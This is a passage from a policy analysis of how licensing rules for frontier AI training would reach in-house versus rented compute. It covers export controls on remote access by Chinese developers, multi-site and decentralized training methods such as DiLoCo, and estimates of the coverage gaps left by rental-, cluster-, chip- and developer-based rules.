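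The Remote Access Security Act still matters because the rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled chips directly, with its own licences and penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

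WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. The agency now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental. A data center challenging the November rule could cite the agency's earlier advice to support its case.

Nvidia has begun to restrict the market as well. It has reportedly told customers that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

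If the limits hold, Chinese developers will need more machines at home, and domestic factories can't replace the lost capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Some of the demand may go to smugglers, as seems to have happened after the United States restricted the last of Nvidia's weaker chips in April 2025.

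If export controls close foreign data centers to Chinese developers, they also weaken an operator-based regime, because operators outside China can no longer check those developers' licences. The remaining training runs would be smaller, but more of them would take place where only the developer, another Chinese company or the Chinese state could see them.

### Why there is no reliable in-house percentage for China

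Chinese cloud companies rent out machines at home and some Chinese companies control machines abroad, so the 64% of compute inside China is not all in-house and the 36% abroad is not all rented.

Published evidence doesn't rule out an in-house share of either 16% or 66% for Chinese developers' compute. The share would be 16% if a quarter of their compute in China were in-house and they rented all the machines they use abroad. It would be 66% if three-quarters of their compute in China were in-house and they controlled half of the machines they use abroad.

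A better estimate would need data on how Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei divide their chips between cloud customers and their own models. It would also need chip counts for the state telecom companies and local governments, information on who bought smuggled chips, and the contracts that determine who controls the machines in Southeast Asia. Finally, it would need the share of chips used for frontier models, because all of the Chinese totals include chips that do other work, such as choosing videos for social media users.

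Congress is considering the China AI Power Report Act, which could supply part of this information. The bill would require a yearly US government assessment of China's chips, data centers and computing capacity, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. The published description doesn't cover who operates or rents the data centers.

The missing data matter less for a combined total than for China alone, because the American fleets are much larger. If half of China's 2.8 million H100e served frontier developers, adding that half to the five American companies' compute would make the combined in-house share 45% under the first set of assumptions and 55% under the second. The American companies' share alone is 52%.

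## Training one model across several data centers and operators

The earlier list of large training runs names a single operator for most models, such as Microsoft for GPT-4.5 or Meta for Llama 3.1. That is accurate if one company's machines handled the whole run. If a run used several companies' machines, each company could check only its own part.

### Why a run might need several sites

Electricity is the main reason to split a training run. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and few places can supply that much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* quotes the head of the American utility NextEra as saying that some sites could readily support 1 gigawatt but that 5 would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process.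 Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that power is easier to find when the load is spread over several counties or states.

Chip supply is another reason to train across several sites. New chips don't reach every site at once, so a company that wants a very large cluster may have to combine new machines in one place with older ones in another. A developer that rents from several suppliers also starts with its chips in different places.

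### What travels between the sites

The simplest way to split a run is data-parallel training, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model. At each step, the sites divide a batch of training text among themselves. Each site calculates how the model's parameters should change to fit its share of the text better, and the result is called a gradient. The sites then average their gradients, and every copy makes the same change:

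$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g_m$ for the gradient from site $m$, $M$ for the number of sites and $\eta$ for the step size. The copies are identical again after each step, so the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch.

The training text can stay where it is, but the gradients have to travel, and a gradient contains one number for every parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, per exchange. Suppose two sites send each other their gradients over a 10-gigabit business internet connection, or over one pair of dedicated optical fibers that carries 51.2 terabits a second:

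$$\frac{16 \times 10^{12}}{10 \times 10^{9}} = 1{,}600 \text{ seconds} \qquad\qquad \frac{16 \times 10^{12}}{51.2 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.3 \text{ seconds}$$

A training step in a very large run might take about 5 seconds of computing. Over the internet connection, the chips would sit idle for 27 minutes after each step.

A method called DiLoCo reduces the waiting by having sites exchange updates less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the total changes to their copies since the version they all started from. A second update rule applies that average to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues from the result. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that this method, run on eight groups of chips, performed as well as conventional training while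 communicating 500 times less.

The table applies this to the trillion-parameter example. It assumes that the chips stop computing during each exchange.

| Link | Time per exchange | Time spent computing, exchange every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 0.3% | 61% |
| 51.2 terabits a second | 0.3 seconds | 94% | over 99.9% |

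Later versions of DiLoCo avoid most of the remaining delay by sending the model in pieces while the chips keep working. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centers. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, conventional training needed 198 gigabits a second and the new method needed 3.3. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 reduced that to 0.84.

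DiLoCo's effect on model quality is less clear. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) infers from other published results that going from one copy of the model to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. By extrapolation, 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a single site. Google found hardly any loss in quality when it tested Decoupled DiLoCo with eight copies, but it relied mostly on benchmark scores, which may be too coarse to show a loss of this size. In one of these tests, ten times as much training text raised the average score on language tasks by 6.7 points. At that rate, losing a third of the compute would lower the average by about 1.2 points, and scores on single tasks often varied by more than that between runs.

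A developer with dedicated fiber may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would exchange gradients after every step. With enough fiber, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, and all the exchanges together would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centers.

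Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before they split training across several. Long links add points of failure, and each state requires its own permits. A future training method might also need more communication than links between distant sites can support.

### One company's own sites

Several companies have already split training across buildings or regions they control. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data-center buildings and suspects there were two to four, close together and perhaps on one campus. OpenAI has said it trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data center, so the Goodyear cluster may have been used for only part of that run. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart.

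Microsoft has built the most ambitious such network, connecting its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job" and lists OpenAI among the users.

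Microsoft made these claims in November 2025, but it did not finish its first Wisconsin data center until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). A full-scale training run across both sites before then is therefore unlikely. Microsoft does not name a model trained across the two sites in either of its accounts.

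*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over much slower links, of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training on the same links. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. The test shows that the method works between distant sites, but the model was far smaller than those at the frontier. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described the work as research in July 2026.

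A developer that owns two sites in the same area won't necessarily train on both together, as SpaceXAI's move from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 shows.

Training runs split across one operator's data centers need not weaken an operator-based regime. If OpenAI trains a model in Wisconsin and Atlanta, Microsoft controls both sites and can add up the hours. But the law must require Microsoft to count each customer's use across all its data centers. If the threshold applied to each site separately, a run could exceed it in total without requiring a licence at any site.

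### Volunteers and small operators on the internet

Some developers want to train models on computers that belong to many people and small companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such training, distinguishes this from cloud companies linking their own clusters. It points out that large data centers have appealed to regulators because they are easy to detect and few companies own them.

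The best-known examples come from the company Prime Intellect. Contributors trained its 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens with about 6 × 10²² FLOP, according to Epoch AI, roughly one eight-thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Their machines trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates.

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by refining an existing 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. More than 800 machines or groups of machines contributed to the training. Prime Intellect went back to centralized training for INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same kind, so the name "INTELLECT" doesn't mean that a model's training was decentralized.

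Other groups have trained models of similar or somewhat greater size. Epoch AI estimates that the largest completed runs of pretraining, a model's main training on text and other data, used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest active network it found in late 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model at about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, Templar would take three and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

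These projects have grown very quickly, however. Epoch AI estimates that their compute has increased about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training has grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. They would reach a fixed threshold much sooner. Starting from 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2025, growth of 20-fold a year would take them past 10²⁶ in

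$$\frac{\ln(10^{26} / 6 \times 10^{23})}{\ln 20} \approx 1.7 \text{ years}$$

That would be in the second half of 2027. Growth from such a small base is a poor guide to future growth, though, and the main limit is how many machines people will contribute. Epoch AI compares two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, could have done a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. The equipment that runs Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Volunteers alone would probably not reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but a network that paid its contributors as Bitcoin does might.

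Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will gather a frontier amount of compute this decade, and thinks frontier companies have little reason to train this way when they can afford efficient data centers. It also warns such projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centers. This limit would first affect thresholds set well below 10²⁶ FLOP.

### One developer with several suppliers

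A frontier developer that rents from several large cloud companies is a more immediate problem for licensing. Anthropic is the clearest example because its shared pool of compute spans several companies' machines and three main chip families.

This doesn't show that Anthropic has ever split one pretraining run between two suppliers. Anthropic could share the pool by sending each whole job to whichever supplier has room. Pretraining on Amazon's and Google's machines together would require a fast link between the two competitors' networks and software that keeps different chips working at compatible speeds. In one of Google's DiLoCo experiments, two kinds of TPU trained a small model together without a clear loss of quality, even though the slowest group of chips ran 18% behind the fastest. But both were Google chips running Google software.

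Reinforcement learning is much easier to divide. Some machines can attempt tasks while others use the scored results to update the model. The machines attempting tasks don't need to exchange anything with one another. They send back text and scores, which take up little space, and occasionally receive a new copy of the model. That copy can be slightly out of date, so the machines can keep working while a newer one is on its way. Epoch AI reports that attempts often come from a version two to five updates old.

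Most of the computing can take place far from the machines that update the model. In INTELLECT-2, the machines making attempts used 80% of the compute, and those doing the updates used the rest.

Generating training data is easier still, because the machines don't need a new copy of the model while they work. A trillion tokens take up roughly 4 terabytes at four bytes each, as much as two gradient exchanges in the trillion-parameter example. The supplier sends that data only once, so a developer could rent chips for this work almost anywhere.

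### What each operator's records would show

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on one cloud with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, generates attempts for reinforcement learning on a second with 4 × 10²⁵, and updates the model on a third with 1 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but no single supplier has handled as much as 10²⁶. The second supplier may even mistake its share for ordinary inference. A developer could split its work this way to avoid a licence, or simply because it rents chips wherever it can find them.

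If every supplier reported each customer's use to the regulator, the regulator could add the reports together. Suppliers would need to use the same unit and identify customers the same way, so that a developer's subsidiaries didn't appear as separate companies. The reports would have to go to the regulator or another neutral body, because some suppliers compete with their customers.

Pooled reports would reveal a developer's total use of rented compute, but not the size of any one run. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. With 16-bit arithmetic and the 34% utilisation used earlier, those chips could perform this much computation in 90 days:

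$$1{,}190{,}000 \times 0.989 \times 10^{15} \times 0.34 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about 30 times a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator adding up reports would find Anthropic above the threshold every quarter, whether it had done one very large training run or thousands of experiments. The combined reports are more informative about a smaller developer, whose total use might come close to the threshold only when it was training a large model.

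To work out the size of a run, the regulator would also need the developer to declare which work at each supplier belonged to that run. The regulator could check part of the declaration against the suppliers' records. If the developer had to account for all its rented chip-hours, the hours it declared for each supplier would have to match that supplier's bills. Matching totals wouldn't prove that the developer had divided the hours honestly between a large run and its experiments, but a supplier could say whether a large block of chips had worked at a steady load throughout the dates in question.

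The software that coordinates a split training run can record much of what a regulator would want to know. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program combines the updates from each group of chips. Its logs can record which groups took part, when they failed or returned, and how many tokens each processed, which is enough to estimate each group's FLOP. Google designed these logs so that engineers could replay a run exactly. A law could require developers to keep similar logs and let each supplier compare its portion of the logs with its own meters.

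The central program runs on ordinary processors, so the most complete record of a run could be in a data center with no AI chips. Record-keeping rules should therefore cover the developer or whoever coordinates the run, as well as the companies that supply the chips. This matters most for projects that train over the internet, like INTELLECT-2, where collecting consistent reports from hundreds of contributors would be much harder than asking Prime Intellect for its logs.

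If a developer does part of a training run on its own machines, no supplier has records of that part. The total from suppliers' pooled records is then only a minimum, and the regulator has to rely on the developer's declaration for the rest.

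## Which compute each kind of rule reaches

A law may cover training that no cloud company can see, depending on what triggers its requirements. The main triggers are renting compute to a customer, possessing a large cluster, keeping chips at a site, and developing a model.

| What triggers the duty | Does it bind a developer on its own machines? | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting compute to a customer | Not unless the rule adds in-house use | The cloud company | In-house use involves no customer |
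| Possessing a large cluster | Yes | A government agency, using the holder's reports | No outside company can refuse a run |
| Keeping chips at a site | Yes | Inspectors, or devices in the chips | Governments must admit inspectors, and some of the technology is unproven |
| Developing a model | Yes | A regulator, mostly using the developer's reports | The regulator may have no second source |

The laws described below require records, reports or safety plans. None requires a licence to train a model, but a licensing law would have to define its scope in similar ways.

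### Rules for renting compute

Egan and Heim (2023) made an early proposal for this kind of rule in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours, convert them into operations, and set warnings at 50% and 80% of a legal threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing an identity check would lose access.

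Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4. Under the earlier assumptions, Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in about 15 hours. The warnings would therefore be of little use for today's largest customers, and a cloud company would have to check those customers before they started.

Egan and Heim's proposal defines a compute provider as "an entity providing access to computing power and infrastructure". It leaves open whether this should include companies that supply their own compute. They thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor their internal use, but they also thought the US president would probably have to issue a new order to cover "in-house use of compute for AI development".

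Egan and Heim also warned that a duty to report can fail without enforcement. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but few complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim suggested paying employees who report violations. That could be especially useful for in-house compute, because the only people who know about an unlicensed run may work for the developer.

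The US Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024. It proposed requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the rental of basic computing resources over the internet, to identify their foreign customers. Providers would also have to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI laws, defines a customer as a person or company that "contracts with an IaaS provider" and covers only services "offered to a consumer". Neither definition would normally cover Google supplying its own AI laboratory with compute.

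The proposal would not have covered much of OpenAI's or Anthropic's rented compute either. The rule would not have applied to an account if the customer and its beneficial owners were all American. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. Microsoft would therefore not have had to report OpenAI's training runs unless OpenAI had a foreign beneficial owner.

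The proposal fits direct leases poorly because it describes an IaaS customer as someone who typically does not control most of the hardware, whereas a developer that leases racks may control all of it. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines that it keeps in another company's building. The American company must report the run, but the example gives the building's owner no such duty.

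Providers would have to report a covered transaction within 15 days after it occurred or after they learned of it. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the chips used. A provider that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The penalty for a $1 billion contract could reach $2 billion, so a cloud company would have a strong reason to report even a lucrative customer's training run.

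AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The Department of Commerce (2024) based it on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which covers the identity checks, is still in force. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the other, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which had provided the authority to require reports on AI training. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed, would also leave out American developers' in-house compute because it concerns foreign access to controlled chips.

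California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers too, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One clause would have imposed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster "when a customer utilizes compute resources" sufficient to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, keep records, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

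Under that clause, SpaceX would have had to check Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 but not SpaceX's own use of Colossus 2 to train Grok. The word "operates" covers both sites, but Grok's training involves no outside customer. Other parts of SB 1047 put safety duties directly on developers, so the bill would still have applied to Grok.

### Four roles for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* explicitly covers in-house compute. Heim and colleagues chose the term "compute provider" instead of "cloud" partly to include companies such as Meta that mostly supply their own compute. They argue that a company should not escape its duties by labelling its use "internal provisions" or by failing to call itself a customer.

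They give compute providers four roles. The table compares how a cloud company and a self-supplying developer would perform each one.

| Role | Cloud company | Developer that supplies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects the site, hardware and network | Does the same work |
| Keeping records | Records who the customer is and how much compute it uses | Records its own use |
| Verifying | Compares the customer's declared use with its actual use | Checks its own declaration |
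| Enforcing | Limits or cuts off the customer's access | Has to stop its own project |

Security and record keeping don't necessarily require a second company. A law could specify how long Google must keep its records and let a regulator inspect them. But verification and enforcement are much less useful when the same management wants the model, declares the training run and decides whether to stop it.

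An in-house operator may still know more about a run than a cloud provider would. Heim and colleagues note that a provider currently has to see a customer's code or data to confirm which data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Google can look at DeepMind's code and data, although it has less reason than an outsider to report what it finds.

A cloud company can delay an unlicensed customer's run by withholding chips, but a regulator would need another way to delay a run on in-house compute. It could require written approval before the run and punish executives who started without it, but it would still have to find out that the run had begun.

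The paper also uses Executive Order 14110 to show how little of this scheme the United States had adopted. The order gave cloud companies a role in reporting foreign customers, while American developers reported their own runs. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to check large American customers as well, so that the government could compare the cloud companies' records with the developers' reports.

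### Rules for possessing a large cluster

Executive Order 14110 also had a reporting duty that applied whether or not a computing cluster was rented to customers. Companies and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster had to report its location and computing power. Google, Meta and xAI therefore came under the same rule as Microsoft and Amazon.

The order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second for machines connected by a network of over 100 gigabits a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security began collecting information in January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning very large models. In September it proposed regular reports.

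That proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), covers "coming into possession of a computing cluster" as well as acquiring or developing one. It keeps the order's speed threshold but raises the network threshold to 300 gigabits a second. It also requires a report on any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, whoever owns the machines.

The proposal does not specify whether to measure the cluster's speed with 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. In H100s, the two possible thresholds are

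$$\frac{10^{20}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 50{,}500 \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{20}}{0.989 \times 10^{15}} \approx 101{,}000$$

Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, would be well above both thresholds, while El Capitan, with about 44,000, would be below both. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would require a report under the 8-bit reading but not the 16-bit one, so a final rule would have to specify which applies.

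A cluster too small to report could still do a very large training run. At 34% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would need this long to perform 10²⁶ operations:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.34 \times 10^{20}} \approx 2.9 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 34 \text{ days}$$

A cluster half that size would need 68 days. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would have to report a run that exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The rule for training runs also matters when a developer splits training across distant sites, because methods such as DiLoCo can work over networks far slower than 300 gigabits a second.

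The two reporting duties would work best for rented compute. Microsoft would report its cluster and OpenAI would report its training run, so the government could check whether the two reports were consistent. Google would file both reports for a Gemini model trained in-house.

This rule covers direct leases more easily than one based on rental would. A special-purpose vehicle that buys Anthropic's chips would acquire the cluster, and Anthropic would arguably come into possession of it. Both companies might have to report the same racks, but that is better than letting each claim that the other is responsible. If the vehicle were foreign, Anthropic would still have a duty to report because it is an American company.

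The proposal's timetable is less suitable for licensing. Companies would report each quarter and include activities planned for the next six months. If a company decided on 16 April to start a 90-day run immediately, its first report on the run would be due on 15 July, when the run was ending. Developers usually plan large runs much earlier, but a licensing rule would need a report before every run.

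The proposal relies on reports by email and written answers to the bureau's questions, with 30 days to reply. The bureau expected the reporting thresholds to affect no more than 15 companies. The law behind the proposal, the Defense Production Act, gives the president broader powers to obtain information for national defense, including the power to inspect records and premises, but the proposal does not set up such inspections.

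An agency could also look for unreported clusters by comparing company reports with grid connections, chip sales and satellite images. By Epoch AI's power figures, 50,500 H100s and the equipment around them draw about 73 megawatts. The comparison might reveal a hidden cluster, but it would not show what a developer had done on a known one.

The immediate reason for the rule proposed in September was an instruction in Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version.

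### Rules for facilities and chips

Some proposals would monitor AI chips wherever they are, whether Google used them itself or rented them to Anthropic. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty of this kind, which no government has adopted.

The treaty would require countries to register clusters above 16 H100e and keep them in monitored facilities. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so it goes much further than a licensing scheme. Swiss universities used about six times that limit to train their Apertus model on a public supercomputer.

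The low threshold makes inspection difficult. Sixteen H100s and their surrounding equipment draw only about 23 kilowatts, so inspectors could not find such a cluster by looking for unusual buildings or power connections and would have to track the chips themselves. Moving the chips into a limited number of declared facilities would make inspection easier, but governments and companies would first have to agree to move them.

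A chip registry would record who holds each chip from sale to disposal. It could cover in-house compute by listing Google or Meta as the holder. For leased chips, it would need to name the company that controls the machines as well as the legal owner. Otherwise, inspectors could trace a chip to a special-purpose vehicle with no staff at the data center.

A registry would also need to detect chips that had moved without permission. One method times a chip's reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because the message cannot travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them:

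$$\text{distance} \leq \frac{\text{speed of light} \times \text{delay}}{2}$$

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so a chip that replies that quickly to a server in Johor cannot be in mainland China. This test helps detect smuggling, but it doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. A chip in Memphis would pass whether it was training Grok or answering questions for Anthropic.

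Checking the computation itself would require more than knowing where it runs. Some recent AI chips have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which can keep code and data private while producing evidence about them. Heim and colleagues describe how a developer might use this to prove to a cloud company or regulator that it ran a required safety test, without revealing the rest of its code or data.

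A regulator that received this evidence directly would not need a cloud company between itself and Google. But Heim and colleagues note that developers have not fully tested these methods in real data centers, and researchers have done less work on using them to measure a training run's compute. A company with physical control of its chips might try to tamper with them, or do an undeclared run on chips that lack the feature. Inspectors would still need to know they had found all the relevant chips.

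This approach could provide an outside check on in-house compute, because a national agency or an international inspectorate would carry it out. The inspectors would need access to commercially sensitive sites and, in some cases, government ones. A treaty that exempted classified machines would leave them unchecked, just as a rule that covers only rented compute leaves Google's in-house compute unchecked.

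### Rules for developers

The AI laws now in force mostly put duties on the company that develops the model, whether it rents, leases or owns its compute.

In the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not the company that supplies the compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Google has this duty for a model trained on its own TPUs, just as Anthropic does for a model trained on Amazon's chips.

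California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a developer that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish plans for managing severe risks and report serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise certain concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 also put their duties on developers.

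These laws reach in-house compute without having to define an operator, and they are harder to avoid through a new lease or a special-purpose vehicle because the developer remains responsible when the chips change hands. Their main weakness is that regulators often have to rely on developers' own reports, and developers have growing incentives to hide unfavorable results, as Heim and colleagues point out.

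Outside estimates are often too imprecise to replace those reports. Claude Opus 4, for example, could fall on either side of SB 53's threshold. Anthropic's cloud suppliers have records of chips and hours that could help settle the question, but for a Gemini model of similar size, Google itself would hold those records.

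## How large a gap each rule would leave

A licensing rule that applied only when one company rents compute to another would have covered 48% of the five leading American developers' compute at the end of 2025, while a rule that applied to every large cluster would have covered all of it. Under either rule, a company separate from the developer could have checked only that 48%.

The table applies each kind of rule to Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025. It treats all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute as rented and the other three developers' compute as in-house.

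| Who must check | Compute covered, thousands of H100e | Covered | Left out | Checked by a separate company | Developers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that rent compute to a separate developer | OpenAI 1,743 + Anthropic 1,190 = 2,933 | 48% | 52% | 48% | Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| Any company that sells cloud services, for all its chips | 2,933 + Google DeepMind 1,583 = 4,516 | 74% | 26% | 48% | Meta, SpaceXAI |
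| The same, once SpaceX counts as a seller | 4,516 + SpaceXAI 615 = 5,131 | 84% | 16% | 48% | Meta |
| Whoever holds a large cluster | 5,131 + Meta 996 = 6,127 | 100% | 0% | 48% | None |

"Covered" means only that the law requires someone to check for a licence. A rule for cloud sellers would make Google check the machines it uses as well as those it rents out, which adds DeepMind's 26% of the compute to the covered share. But Google owns DeepMind, so it would be checking its own lab. Under a rule for every large cluster, developers or their parent companies would check 52% of the compute.

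The results for Google and Meta depend on uncertain estimates of how much compute their laboratories get. Covering Google adds 18% of the total if DeepMind's fleet is at the low end of its 90% interval and 36% if it is at the high end, with the other fleets at their medians. The same method gives Meta a share of 11% to 24%. The last row also assumes that every site is large enough to trigger the rule, or that the law adds a company's sites together. SpaceXAI's smaller sites had about 61,000 H100e in total, so they could fall below the threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

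Counting training runs gives similar results. Of the 15 large runs with a FLOP estimate and a reasonably clear operator, a rental rule would have missed six, or 40%. A rule for cloud sellers, which would also have covered Google, would have missed four, or only Meta's two Llama runs if xAI had also counted as a seller. Measured by FLOP, however, covering Google would have cut the uncovered share only from 72% to 68%, because Grok 3 and Grok 4 make up most of the total. Covering xAI as well would have cut it to 6%.

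### Who counts as a seller

SpaceX became a seller of compute in May 2026, when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. From then on, a rule covering all of a seller's chips would also have covered the machines that train Grok. That coverage could lapse if SpaceX ended all its leases. A company could also avoid the rule by moving its training machines into a subsidiary that sells no compute, unless the law treated the whole corporate group as one seller.

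Meta is a harder case because its enterprise business sells access to models, but by early December 2026 the company had not announced any sale of raw computing capacity.

Heim and colleagues' definition of compute provision excludes services that only offer ready-made models, so Meta would not count as a seller under it. A broader definition would include Meta and close the remaining 16% gap. It would also cover any machines that OpenAI or Anthropic controlled directly, since both sell access to their models, but each developer would then be checking itself on those machines.

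### Colossus 1 and Anthropic's direct leases

Two changes in 2026 affect the gap that the rental rule would leave, in opposite directions. The lease of Colossus 1 turned in-house compute into rented compute, while Anthropic began to lease chips that it will probably control itself. The calculations here are illustrative because they apply both changes to the December 2025 fleets, and every fleet has grown since then.

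Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e. Counting it as rented reduces the in-house share to

$$\frac{3{,}194{,}000 - 300{,}000}{6{,}127{,}000} \approx 47\%$$

With the 250,000 H100e implied by Mirae Asset's count of the chips, the share would be 48%.

If Anthropic also directly controls a fifth of its compute, roughly the share of direct leases in the value of its named contracts, that fifth would be 298,000 of the 1,490,000 H100e it would have with Colossus 1 added. Those 298,000 H100e would almost exactly cancel the effect of the Colossus lease.

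| Change to the 2025 fleets | Left out by a rental rule | Left out by a rule for cloud sellers, including SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 16% |
| Anthropic rents Colossus 1 | 47% | 16% |
| Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and directly controls a fifth of its enlarged fleet | 52% | 21% |
| Anthropic directly controls a fifth of its original fleet, and Colossus 1 stays in-house | 56% | 20% |

The rule for cloud sellers leaves a larger gap when Anthropic controls its own machines, because Anthropic doesn't rent out computing capacity. The rule covers SpaceX and Google, but not a former customer that now runs its own chips.

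The last two rows assume that no outside company controls access to the leased machines. If Fluidstack, which runs the buildings, also controls the network, the law could treat it as the operator, and the 52% in the third row would return to 47%. The contract that determines who controls the network is unpublished.

Anthropic's first lease covers at least 1.4 million H100e, far more than the 298,000 assumed here. Anthropic's rented capacity is growing quickly too, so the lease alone doesn't show whether the gap in late 2026 was larger or smaller than 52%.

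### Why a small gap can still be too large

A gap of 16% sounds much safer than one of 52%, but a developer could do a frontier training run in either. At 34% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, Meta's 996,000 H100e could match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{996{,}000 \times 0.989 \times 10^{15} \times 0.34} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 17 \text{ days}$$

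Even a rule that covered 99% of the five developers' compute would leave room for an unlicensed run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 1% of that compute. The assumptions in the Meta calculation give a lower figure, about 38,000 H100s.

The percentages are an imperfect guide to the risk because developers don't choose machines at random. A developer that wants to avoid a licence check will choose machines the rule doesn't cover, and it needs only one large cluster.

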